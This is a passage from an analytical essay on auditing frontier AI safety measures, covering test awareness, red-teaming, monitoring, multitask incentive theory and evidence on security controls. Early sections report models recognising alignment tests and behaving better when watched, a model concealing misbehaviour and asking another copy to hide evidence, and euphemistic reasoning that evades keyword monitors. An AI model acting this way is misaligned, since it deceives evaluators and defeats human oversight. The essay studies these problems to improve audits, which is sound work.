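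In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported results from an experimental OpenAI training run. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, say the run was part of o3's training, before any safety training. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work, describes it as a run from a bigger model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that the training included no alignment exercises, so the model did not learn this by practising alignment tests. On capability tests, the same measure stayed at zero.

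Researchers also have evidence that this awareness changes what a model does. In an experiment Hobbhahn describes, covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed reasoning that showed the awareness from the model's transcripts, and fell when they inserted such reasoning where it had been absent. The effect was clear but partial, and awareness does not always improve behaviour. In several of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, the model reasoned more and more about graders and oversight but misbehaved about as often as before.

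A model's ability to recognise tests weakens re-performance, the strongest kind of evidence in a financial audit. Repeating a test protects against mistakes and fraud by the company's staff. But if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, it will probably recognise the repeat and behave well again. The auditor's result will match the company's, and a second auditor's would too, so by that standard the finding is highly checkable. All of them may still be wrong about how the model behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

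Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. Hobbhahn asks how far to trust the remaining 80% of runs, in which the model may have recognised the test without writing it down. In one OpenAI test of whether a model would falsify records, reasoning about graders and oversight appeared in 54.9% of runs at the end of capability training and 2.7% in the released o3, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or taught it not to write such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which happened.

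The effect of all this on published results is hard to estimate. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute on about 19 safety benchmarks. In roughly 3% to 6% of runs, the model wrote that it might be under evaluation, and in those runs it refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, that would raise the average refusal rate by only about one percentage point (6% of 18). The distortion could be much larger if models often recognise a test without writing that they do. Models can recognise tests when asked to. The 12 that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial developer's family scored highest. But a model that can recognise tests when asked may not do so unprompted.

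Some evaluators are still fairly confident in what these tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR there was strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. But he said it was very difficult to be sure that results reveal much about behavior outside the settings tested. An auditor who reports an alignment result should therefore describe the setting and include expert judgment on how likely the model was to recognize it as a test.

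### Whether a misuse filter withstands determined people

The harmless test phrase described earlier can show that a filter is running on every route to the model. To learn whether the filter withstands determined misuse, a developer hires a red team to try to get dangerous help past it. An auditor can confirm how many people took part, for how many hours, against which version of the filter, and which attempts it blocked. But an expert has to judge whether the team was any good and read the answers that got through, because a reply that looks alarming to a lay reader may contain nothing beyond what is in a standard textbook.

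If the red team makes 300 attempts and the filter blocks them all, the sampling table for access grants would give an upper bound of 1.0% on the share of attempts that succeed. That reasoning is sound for access grants because the auditor draws at random from a fixed list. But a red team's attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try, so a method that nobody on the team thought of could work every time.

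Even if the bound held, it would give little assurance. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). The filter would then protect people mainly if the company monitored for failed attempts and closed the account. A red-team report that gives only the percentage of attempts blocked does not show how long a persistent person would need to succeed.

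Brundage and colleagues note that the effectiveness of red-teaming depends on the testers' skill, and that assessments of protective measures are rare compared with assessments of the models themselves. They recommend the approach of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems by looking for unexpected weaknesses instead of working through a list. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

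### Whether monitoring catches enough

An auditor of a monitoring system can confirm what share of traffic the software scans, how many alerts it raised, and how quickly staff dealt with them. These figures don't include the incidents the software missed, but an auditor can estimate those by planting known misconduct. If the auditor hides 50 staged episodes among real transcripts and the monitor flags 47, it catches about 94% of episodes like those. Experts then have to judge whether the staged episodes resemble what a capable model or a clever user would do.

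METR has built a prototype test of this sort for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools. It measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks, and how well agents avoid being caught. In March 2026 METR also published the results of red-teaming Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. Misconduct can be hard to spot even in plain text. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied reasoning in which the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for the people or programs judging it, which a monitor searching for "evaluation" would have missed. They needed extensive manual review to work out what those words meant.

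A low count of incidents is ambiguous for the same reason. OpenAI shared with METR incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. METR took some reassurance from this, since monitoring that detects overt misconduct would probably also detect something worse. But METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A falling number of incidents could therefore mean that monitoring has become less effective. METR considers this impossible to validate in a traditional test before release, because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR try something closer to that in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from AI agents working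 inside the companies.

### Safety culture

Safety culture is how people in a company treat risk when nobody is checking, and whether they feel able to raise a concern that could delay a launch. An auditor can check whether a reporting channel exists, whether the company has a rule against retaliation, and how long managers took to answer each report. As with monitoring, a year without reports is hard to interpret. There may have been nothing to object to, or staff may have learned that objecting to a launch damages a career.

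Interviews and surveys reveal more about whether staff feel free to speak, but they produce opinions that someone has to weigh. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of model use for having too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and the same criticisms would apply to a survey on this question. Employees may also be wary of speaking candidly to an auditor their employer hired. Brundage and colleagues found that few outside assessments of AI companies examine safety culture. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of commercial pressure overriding safety concerns under a system that relied too heavily on the manufacturer to certify itself. They conclude from other safety-critical industries that effective reporting needs structural independence and protection from retaliation. Auditors can check an organisation chart for independence and a written policy for protection, but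 employees may not trust the policy.

### Checkability as a matter of degree

A single safeguard usually involves some claims an auditor can check directly and others that need expert judgment. Whether a filter is on is about as easy to check as a login policy, but judging how well it resists a skilled person takes an expert. Similarly, an auditor can check where a cap on outbound data is set, but deciding whether that setting is low enough requires expert judgment. Checkability is therefore better assessed for each claim than for a safeguard as a whole.

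The definition of a checkable safeguard suggests measuring the reliability of expert judgment by how often two competent auditors with the same records would agree. They should almost always agree on whether an account needs a second factor to log in. OpenAI's two groups of reviewers identified the same kinds of fault in 74% of cases when they examined broken programming tasks. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, so the two groups agreed well on whether a task was broken and less well on why. The scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon gave answers that differ by a factor of more than 20. Some kinds of expert judgment are more reliable than others, and a regulator could find out how reliable a particular kind is by giving the same file to two teams.

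Agreement is only part of what an audit needs. Auditors can agree on the result of a test that the model recognised as a test, yet that result may be a poor measure of how the model behaves elsewhere. Auditors can also raise agreement artificially by asking an easier question, such as whether an evaluation took place instead of whether it was any good. Pre-registration, private test sets and reporting standards can make some of the harder questions easier to check, but METR's standing rule on cheating shows that a rule can settle which number to report without making that number a good measurement.

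Because some parts of an evaluation are easier to check than others, effort might move within the evaluation team, from looking for better prompts to documenting the prompts already in use, just as it might move from evaluations to access logs. A law that requires audits of evaluations does not prevent this, since an auditor can spend the whole engagement confirming that the listed tasks ran and the scores add up. The shift would be easier to notice if audit reports gave a separate conclusion for each step of an evaluation and stated whether it came from records or from an expert's opinion. If a report contained four confirmations from records and no opinion on elicitation, readers would know that the auditor had left elicitation out.

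## Theory: what happens when only some safeguards can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this kind of shift in effort in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models an employer who can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests missed, such as encouraging curiosity, and drill the basic skills the tests covered. These opponents preferred a fixed wage with no bonus.

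### A worker with two tasks

In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The effort is a burden to the worker and benefits the employer. The employer sees only a signal for each task, equal to the effort plus random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a commission on each signal. A higher commission gets more work done, but it makes the worker's income depend more on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that.

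Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best commission on task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more work on each task. The denominator lowers the commission as the worker's dislike of risk (r) or the measurement error (σ₁²) grows. C₁₂ is how much doing more of one task raises the worker's cost of extra work on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it.

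The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much of task 2 the worker drops for each additional unit of task 1. So a reward for task 1 is worthwhile only if B₁ is greater than B₂ multiplied by that ratio. If an extra unit of evaluation work protects twice as much as an extra unit of work on access controls, and each extra unit on controls takes half a unit from evaluations, the best reward for controls is zero, even when an auditor can measure the controls perfectly.

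The worry about AI audits combines two claims, one about each of these quantities. The protection claim is that B₁ is small compared with B₂, and the displacement claim is that C₁₂/C₂₂ is large. Rewarding controls can still do good if each claim is partly true, because the harm depends on the product of the two quantities. C₁₂ can also be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. The employer should then reward the measurable task more than if the tasks were unrelated.

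In a stricter version of the model, the worker has one stock of attention and doesn't mind which task it goes to. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this version to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. Any such bonus would draw all the builder's attention to speed, leaving none for care or helpful advice. If a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best with a fixed price. This result depends on the model's assumption that the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus.

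The evidence they cite is about how companies pay people. Fast-food franchisees, who own their outlets, keep at least 90% of additional sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent agents. Both patterns fit the model, but neither shows how much effort people shift when someone starts measuring part of their job.

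### Ten units of effort

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on where the effort comes from. A developer has 10 units of effort to divide between checkable controls, *c*, and evaluation work, *e*. Protection is 2√c + 4√e. Because of the square roots, each additional unit of either kind of work adds less protection than the one before. The coefficients build in the protection claim by making a given amount of evaluation work protect twice as much as the same amount of work on controls.

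Without an audit, the developer divides its effort to get the most protection. One more unit of controls adds about 1/√c and one more unit of evaluations adds about 2/√e. These gains are equal when *e* is four times *c*, so the developer picks *c* = 2 and *e* = 8. Protection is then 2√2 + 4√8, or about 14.1.

Then an audit begins to reward controls, perhaps with easier sales to governments or cheaper insurance, and the developer values the reward for each unit of *c* as much as one unit of protection. It now maximises 2√c + 4√e + c. The maximum is where 1/√c + 1 = 2/√e, which gives *c* ≈ 7.8 and *e* ≈ 2.2. Protection falls by 19%, to about 11.5, although the company can show the auditor nearly four times as much work on controls.

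If the developer instead hires people to do the extra work on controls and keeps all 8 units of evaluation work, protection rises to about 16.9.

| Case | Controls (*c*) | Evaluations (*e*) | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2 | 8 | 14.1 |
| Reward of 1 per unit of *c*, total effort fixed at 10 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| Reward of 0.2 per unit of *c*, total effort fixed at 10 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 14.0 |
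| Audit brings in new effort, evaluations unchanged | 7.8 | 8 | 16.9 |

### What decides between the outcomes

Whether the audit increases protection depends mostly on where the extra work on controls comes from. In the example, *c* rises by 5.8 units. Protection stays above its original 14.1 if evaluations lose no more than about 3.4 of those units, so at least two-fifths of the extra work must be new. Whether a real developer could manage that probably depends on which resource is short. It can hire security engineers from other industries, but few people can judge a bioweapons evaluation, and spending more won't quickly increase their number. If the controls need only engineers, they may take nothing from the evaluations. If they also need time from the executives who decide on releases, or part of the few weeks before a launch, they compete with the evaluations.

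Only a strong reward reduces protection much. A reward of 0.2 lowers it just from 14.1 to 14.0, because near the best division of effort, a unit of one kind of work adds about as much protection as a unit of the other.

The example also assumes that the unaudited developer already divides its effort in the way that protects people most. This makes auditing look worse, because an audit can then help only by adding effort. If a developer had instead put all 10 units into evaluations, protection would be about 12.6, and moving effort to controls would keep protection above that level as long as *c* stayed below 6.4. But developers may be more likely to neglect evaluations than controls. A developer loses money if someone steals its model weights, whereas much of the harm from a misused model falls on other people. A company that thinks mainly of its own losses would therefore tend to favor controls,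 and an audit that rewards controls would worsen that imbalance.

Some controls make evaluations easier to do well, which is the case where C₁₂ is negative. For example, an evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model will be released, and a good release record identifies it. An auditor who insists on the record therefore helps the evaluation too.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies besides lowering the reward, such as dividing the jobs. If one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, the employer can reward the first person strongly without drawing effort away from the other tasks. A developer could do this with a security team whose bonuses depend on audit results and an evaluation team whose bonuses don't. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can regroup tasks. The two teams can also still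 compete for one budget.

The other remedy is to limit the competing activities. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Similarly, a developer could forbid managers to move evaluators to other work in the month before a launch. An auditor could check compliance from staffing records without being able to judge the evaluations. The rule would protect the evaluators' time but wouldn't make them better at their work.

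### When people work on the measure itself

The extra work on controls discussed so far has been real, but people can also raise a score without improving what it measures. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students answers to the statewide test of basic skills to improve her performance rating. This would have raised their scores without teaching them anything.

This is the behaviour behind Goodhart's law. For example, a company can meet the limit of 50 people who may work directly with the weights by removing some people's access, or by giving a team of ten one shared account. Both shorten the list, but the shared account doesn't reduce the number of people with access. In the example with ten units, if half of the 7.8 units of work on controls went into measures that only look protective, like the shared account, protection would fall from 11.5 to about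 9.9.

Gaming and displacement need different remedies. An auditor can catch a shared account by comparing logins with people's working hours, or by asking staff to log in while the auditor watches. Better checks like these stop a company from faking its controls, but they don't replace the staff that evaluations lost to those controls. The company may even move more people out of evaluations to run the controls properly.

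### Audits that change what an organisation values

The economic model assumes that measurement changes people's incentives but not what they want. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), describes a deeper effect in *The Audit Society* (1999), which traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations meet those demands by formalising their work so that outsiders can examine it. Power argues that audits impose their own values on organisations and often have "unintended and dysfunctional consequences" for them. According to an LSE summary of his research, organisations adopted quantitative performance measures to become auditable. They then adjusted their work to fit the measures.

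Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, later proposed a model of how this happens from day to day. It starts with the audit trail, the ordinary records that let someone reconstruct what was done. In this model, keeping the trail produces accounts that an auditor can check, and it also disposes the people who keep it to go on producing such accounts. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents the model as an answer to critics of the earlier book.

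In an evaluation team, the change might start with a sensible request to record every prompt. After a year of audits, a researcher planning a new test might choose a fixed list of questions with a clear score over an afternoon of improvised attempts to get something dangerous out of the model, because the improvised session leaves messy records. Nobody has cut the team's budget, and a count of staff hours would show no displacement. The effect could also outlast the audits, because the researcher now thinks the tidy test is better.

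Power argues in the 2021 paper that accounting and auditing do not inherently subvert value and may add it. An evaluation team that had kept poor records could well do better science after learning to keep good ones. Power describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it leads to worse work, so his account is a reason to look for the effect at AI companies, not evidence that it has happened there.

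### Compliance kept apart from daily work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan reached a different conclusion about the same kind of pressure. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argue that many formal structures, such as departments, policies and procedures, exist because society expects a respectable organisation to have them. Organisations that adopt these structures gain legitimacy and resources and are more likely to survive, whether or not the structures help with the work. Meyer and Rowan call the institutional rules that organisations adopt in this way *myths*. To keep up appearances, they say, organisations reduce internal coordination and control and decouple the formal structure from their ongoing activities.

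For example, a developer might set up a safety committee because customers and regulators expect one. The committee meets monthly and keeps minutes, but three executives still make release decisions in a chat and tell the committee afterwards.

Decoupling makes an audit less useful, but it also limits displacement. If the formal side has little to do with the daily work, the evaluators carry on as before while someone else produces the documents. Suppose the developer with 10 units spends 1 on documents that protect nobody and divides the other 9 in the best way. Protection falls from 14.1 to 13.4, compared with 11.5 when the audit changes how people spend their time. A company that produces documents for a badly designed audit without changing its work may therefore be safer than one that takes the audit seriously.

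Checkable safeguards are harder to decouple from actual practice than judgment-based ones. A company can't easily keep a login policy for show if the auditor tries to log in with only a password, but it can keep a committee for show for years, because the minutes look the same whether or not anyone listens to it. So the controls that an auditor tests directly will probably be real, while the parts of an audit about decisions and culture are likely to be ceremonial.

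### The case for clear rules

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, such as keeping below a speed limit of 50. A standard states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and someone decides afterwards whether the driver met it. Safeguards that an auditor can check suit rules, while a duty to evaluate a model well is usually a standard.

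Rules have advantages that people worried about displacement can overlook. They tell a developer what will count as compliance before it spends any money. They limit favouritism, because an inspector who wants to go easy on a well-connected company has to misstate a fact rather than just judge it generously. They are also easy to enforce, as the ban on personal calls shows. Holmstrom and Milgrom go further and treat the rigid rules of bureaucracies as the best response when performance is hard to measure and reward. On that view, the difficulty of judging evaluations is a reason to have firm rules around them.

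Writing a good rule takes work, which is easier to justify when the rule will be applied many times. Few companies build frontier models, but lawmakers can borrow existing rules on multi-factor authentication and access logs, which banks and hospitals also need. Evaluation rules would have to be written for a handful of companies and rewritten as models change, so the balance favours standards for evaluations.

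The strongest argument for rules is their effect on careless companies. Most checkable duties set a minimum, whereas the ten-unit example rewarded the developer for every extra unit of controls without limit. Once every account needs a second factor, more work on authentication brings the company no further reward, so it no longer has that reason to move evaluators to authentication. In the example, a legal minimum of 2 units of controls would not affect the careful developer, which already complies, but it would raise protection from zero to 2.8 at a developer that had done nothing. A minimum of 4 units would reduce protection at the careful developer by only about 0.3 and raise it by 4.0 at the other.

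The example also understates how much the careless company gains, because it simply adds the two kinds of protection together. Stolen weights run without the developer's filters, so a minimum level of security also protects the value of the judgment-based work.

This case has a weak point. A careless company may have done a little evaluation work and no security. Suppose it puts 2 units of effort into evaluations, which gives protection of about 5.7. If the law requires 2 units of controls and the company refuses to increase its total effort, it drops its evaluations and protection halves to 2.8. If it adds 2 units instead, protection rises to 8.5. We need evidence to know which response is common, and the answer could differ between a large developer and a small one that is short of money.

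### Where the auditor looks

Auditors also have limited time and several tasks, so the same model applies to them. A day spent matching access grants to approvals gives an auditor a result to report, while a day spent judging the quality of a red team's work may end in an opinion that the company disputes. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can draw auditors towards whatever is easiest to assess. They call the result an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines part of a company correctly but draws a conclusion about the whole company from it.

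They describe four ways this happens. The first is the case of the well-defended public service with exposed weights. Second, a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor can find the flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier system that few outsiders know about. Third, an audit can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Fourth, parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software lets it carry out a long chain of actions. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low.

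More detailed checklists would not remove these errors, because they can occur even when every item is correct. Giving auditors more freedom would let them look where the risk is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They warn that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. But a bad auditor could use the same freedom to avoid looking where the risk is. Freedom also invites what accountants call opinion shopping, a company's search for a favourable auditor. Auditors who know this have a reason to be agreeable, and experiments have tested how the way auditors are paid affects what they report.

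They propose keeping the goals of an audit general and lasting, letting the methods change with the technology, and setting up an independent body to inspect the auditors. The inspecting body would face the same problem, since it must also decide whether an expert's opinion was sound. They suggest that it could have a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit, and that published measures of audit quality could include how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

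Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have first-hand knowledge but also stand to benefit from demand for expert audits. They reason mostly from finance, aviation and other industries, and they don't estimate how often AI auditors have missed a serious risk while checking something easier.

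## Studies of how much checkable controls protect

The ten-unit example assumed that evaluation work protects twice as much as the same amount of work on controls. No outcome data exist for estimating how much either protects in frontier AI. But in ordinary computer security and in surgery, researchers have compared break-ins, insurance claims and deaths with and without measures that an auditor can easily check.

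### Multi-factor authentication

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how often attackers break into business accounts with and without a second factor. All six authors worked at Microsoft, which sells the login service they studied.

The researchers started from accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of logins by hand and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with multi-factor authentication and 15,195 on accounts without it. Reviewers never see most break-ins, so the researchers adjusted these counts with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported behavior such as drug use. They took a random sample of all accounts, estimated what share of break-ins the reviewers had seen, and divided each count by that share. They estimated that attackers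 broke into 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% of accounts without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

The scaling accounts for part of that result. The researchers estimated that reviewers had seen between 2.2% and 3.0% of break-ins on protected accounts but only about 0.2% of those on unprotected accounts, so they multiplied the unprotected count by a factor about 12 times as large as the one for protected accounts. If reviewers had seen the same share in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. Administrators also decided which accounts needed a second factor, and those who require one probably take other precautions too, which may account for some of the reduction credited to authentication.

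A smaller group in the same study gives better evidence. Among 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 with a second factor where an attacker had definitely tried the stolen password. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed 1.66% of the time with text-message codes and just under 1% of the time with an authenticator app. Every attacker in this group had the right password, so the result can't be due to more careful administrators.

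Protection falls as attackers try harder. Meyer and colleagues cite Google's 2019 figures for consumer accounts, where extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing (deceptive messages sent to many people) and 76% of targeted attacks. Google was also reporting on its own service.

These percentages are for single accounts, but an attacker can enter a company through any of its accounts. If a company has 1,000 accounts that face the average risk in Microsoft's estimates, and break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one break-in over the five months is about 8% when every account has a second factor and about 44% when 50 accounts are exempt. An auditor could accurately report that 95% of accounts have a second factor, and the company would still be almost six times as likely to suffer a break-in as one with full coverage.

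### Insurance claims

Insurance data measure harm to whole companies. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the probability of an incident among companies that answered no by the probability among those that answered yes, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

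The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that enforces secure settings on a company's systems and restores them if they change. Managing administrator rights on individual computers scored 2.92, and a monitoring team with set alert thresholds scored 2.19. Requiring multi-factor authentication scored much lower, at 1.25 for remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Only companies that required it in all three places had a clear advantage, with a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents.

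The 31% is more consistent with Microsoft's 99% than it seems. Many claims don't involve stolen passwords, and the example of 1,000 accounts shows how much a few exemptions can weaken protection. Marsh McLennan likewise concluded that authentication has a strong effect only when a company implements it fully.

The ratios are still a poor guide to each control's own effect. Marsh McLennan relied on companies' own answers and analyzed each control separately, even though companies with one good control usually have others. The 5.58 ratio for enforcing secure settings also depends on the few companies without that control, because 96% of respondents said they had it. If 1,000 companies had answered, only 40 would have lacked it. With 19 incidents among the other 960, four incidents among the 40 would give a ratio of about 5, and two would give about 2.5.

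The results for patching (installing fixes for known software flaws) are also odd. Companies that aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, compared with 1.57 for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. Only 24% of companies fixed high-severity flaws that fast, while 53% did so for critical ones, so the higher ratio probably reflects how well-run those companies were more than the effect of the fixes.

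Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis in 2025 with thousands of organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), multi-factor authentication had become almost universal and so did less to distinguish safe companies from unsafe ones. It may still have protected them, but claims data can't show the value of a control that nearly every company has, because there are too few companies without it for comparison.

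Most of the remaining difference lay in how well companies used their controls. Marsh reports in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) that phishing-resistant authentication was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other kinds. Each additional 25% of computers covered by software that detects and responds to attacks was associated with a further 10% reduction. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Help Net Security reports that up-to-date content and realistic exercises mattered more in staff training than the number of sessions.

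An auditor can check some of these differences in quality directly, such as the type of second factor and the share of computers covered. Judging whether a rehearsal was realistic or the training was good requires an expert. The 2025 results therefore give auditors reason to ask more exact questions about checkable controls and to bring in experts.

### Security training

Staff training is very easy to audit, because the system that delivers it records who finished and when. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested how much it helps at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight rounds in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked the link in the email saw a training page, and each group got a different kind of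 page. In the fifth group, employees who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Few learned much from the training pages, since they closed 37% to 51% of the pages immediately, depending on the kind, and completed only 24%.

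Every employee also had to take a security course once a year. Those who had just finished it clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. On average, 84% of employees were up to date with the course when a phishing email arrived. An auditor could have confirmed that figure from the records, but would have learned almost nothing from it about how well the medical centre could resist phishing.

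The trial covered a single employer and counted clicks, which don't always lead to a break-in. Everyone had to take the annual course, so the researchers could compare only recent training with older training. More encouragingly, employees who completed an interactive training page were later 19% less likely to click than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may be because people who finish such pages are more careful to begin with, although finishing the non-interactive pages brought no similar benefit.

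In 2023 Marsh McLennan found a ratio of 1.76 in the insurance data for running phishing exercises at least annually, meaning that companies that ran them had about 43% fewer incidents. In the randomised trial, training after a failed exercise reduced the likelihood of clicking by only about 9.5%. The two figures measure different things, and exercises might help in ways the trial didn't examine, such as by prompting staff to report suspicious emails sooner. But much of the gap probably arises because companies that run exercises are better protected in other ways, which could also inflate Marsh McLennan's other ratios, including the 5.58.

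Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may do better with technical measures, such as physical security keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Both are also easy to check, so replacing a weak safeguard with a stronger one doesn't always make an auditor's job harder.

### The Cyber Essentials scheme

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and submits its answers for review. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

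In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, claimed that the government could now prove that the Cyber Essentials certification scheme improves security. Her main evidence was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. According to the NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, this figure comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with certification. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) commissioned from a research company, cites an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data.

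The insurance comparison covered organisations with the same policy, which removes some differences between them. But certification is voluntary for most organisations, and The Record, a cyber security news outlet, reported that fewer than 1% of those eligible held a certificate in early 2024. Such a small group is unlikely to be typical. The scheme may well reduce claims, but it's unclear how much of the 92% is due to the scheme and how much to the habits of organisations that seek certification.

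DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. They didn't count attacks, because attacks can be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Organisations that had never had a certificate reported similarly high confidence in their own understanding of security, so confidence is weak evidence of actual protection.

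The evidence about the controls themselves is better, though it concerns software flaws rather than attacks. In a 2015 study cited by DSIT, Such and colleagues judged that the five controls would deal with 99% of 200 flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet. In 2019 Such and colleagues examined 137 flaws that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized businesses. The controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%.

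In the survey, 76% of certificate holders said they had taken security measures beyond the five controls. This is some evidence against the idea that checkable requirements crowd out other work, although organisations were reporting on themselves and might have taken those measures anyway. A broader certificate did not guarantee that an organisation had the basic controls in place. Among 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, a broader security standard, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five.

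The UK government claims in *Cyber Essentials scheme*, its overview for organisations, that the scheme's controls help protect against "almost all cyber threats". But DSIT's evaluators warn that the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks.

### Surgical checklists

The surgical safety checklist is a safety measure that is easy to record and hard to do well. It asks the operating team to pause and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths and complications fell after hospitals in several countries introduced a checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use one. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths or complications after that change, even though hospitals reported very high compliance.

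Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced and did not assign hospitals to it at random, so other changes could have affected the results. The hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied were taking part in a project to introduce the checklist well, while Ontario's hospitals were responding to a mandate.

The Ontario result has at least two possible explanations. Teams may have ticked the boxes without really pausing to talk, in which case an audit of the forms would have passed hospitals that had changed very little. The surgeon Lucian Leape thought it likely that teams had not really used the checklist, as he wrote in an editorial on the study. Alternatively, teams may already have been making most of the checks, so the mandate added little. Better inspection would help in the first case but not in the second. A later randomised trial in Norway, by Haugen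 and colleagues, found fewer complications when surgical teams used the checklist, so Ontario's result is not good evidence that the checks are useless.

### Expert ratings of AI safeguards

Outcome data for frontier AI are lacking, so expert opinion is the nearest substitute. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well each of 27 measures drawn from the literature would work. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They considered a broad range of the measures effective and technically feasible, and they emphasised external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency.

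These principles involve both checkable and judgment-based safeguards. An auditor can easily confirm that a company published a safety report or gave an outside evaluator access to a model, but needs judgment to decide whether the report was candid or the evaluator had enough time and access. Proactive evaluation depends most on judgment. The experts' support for it is therefore some evidence for the protection claim, but they also supported a broad range of measures, which counts against simply ranking checkable ones at the bottom.

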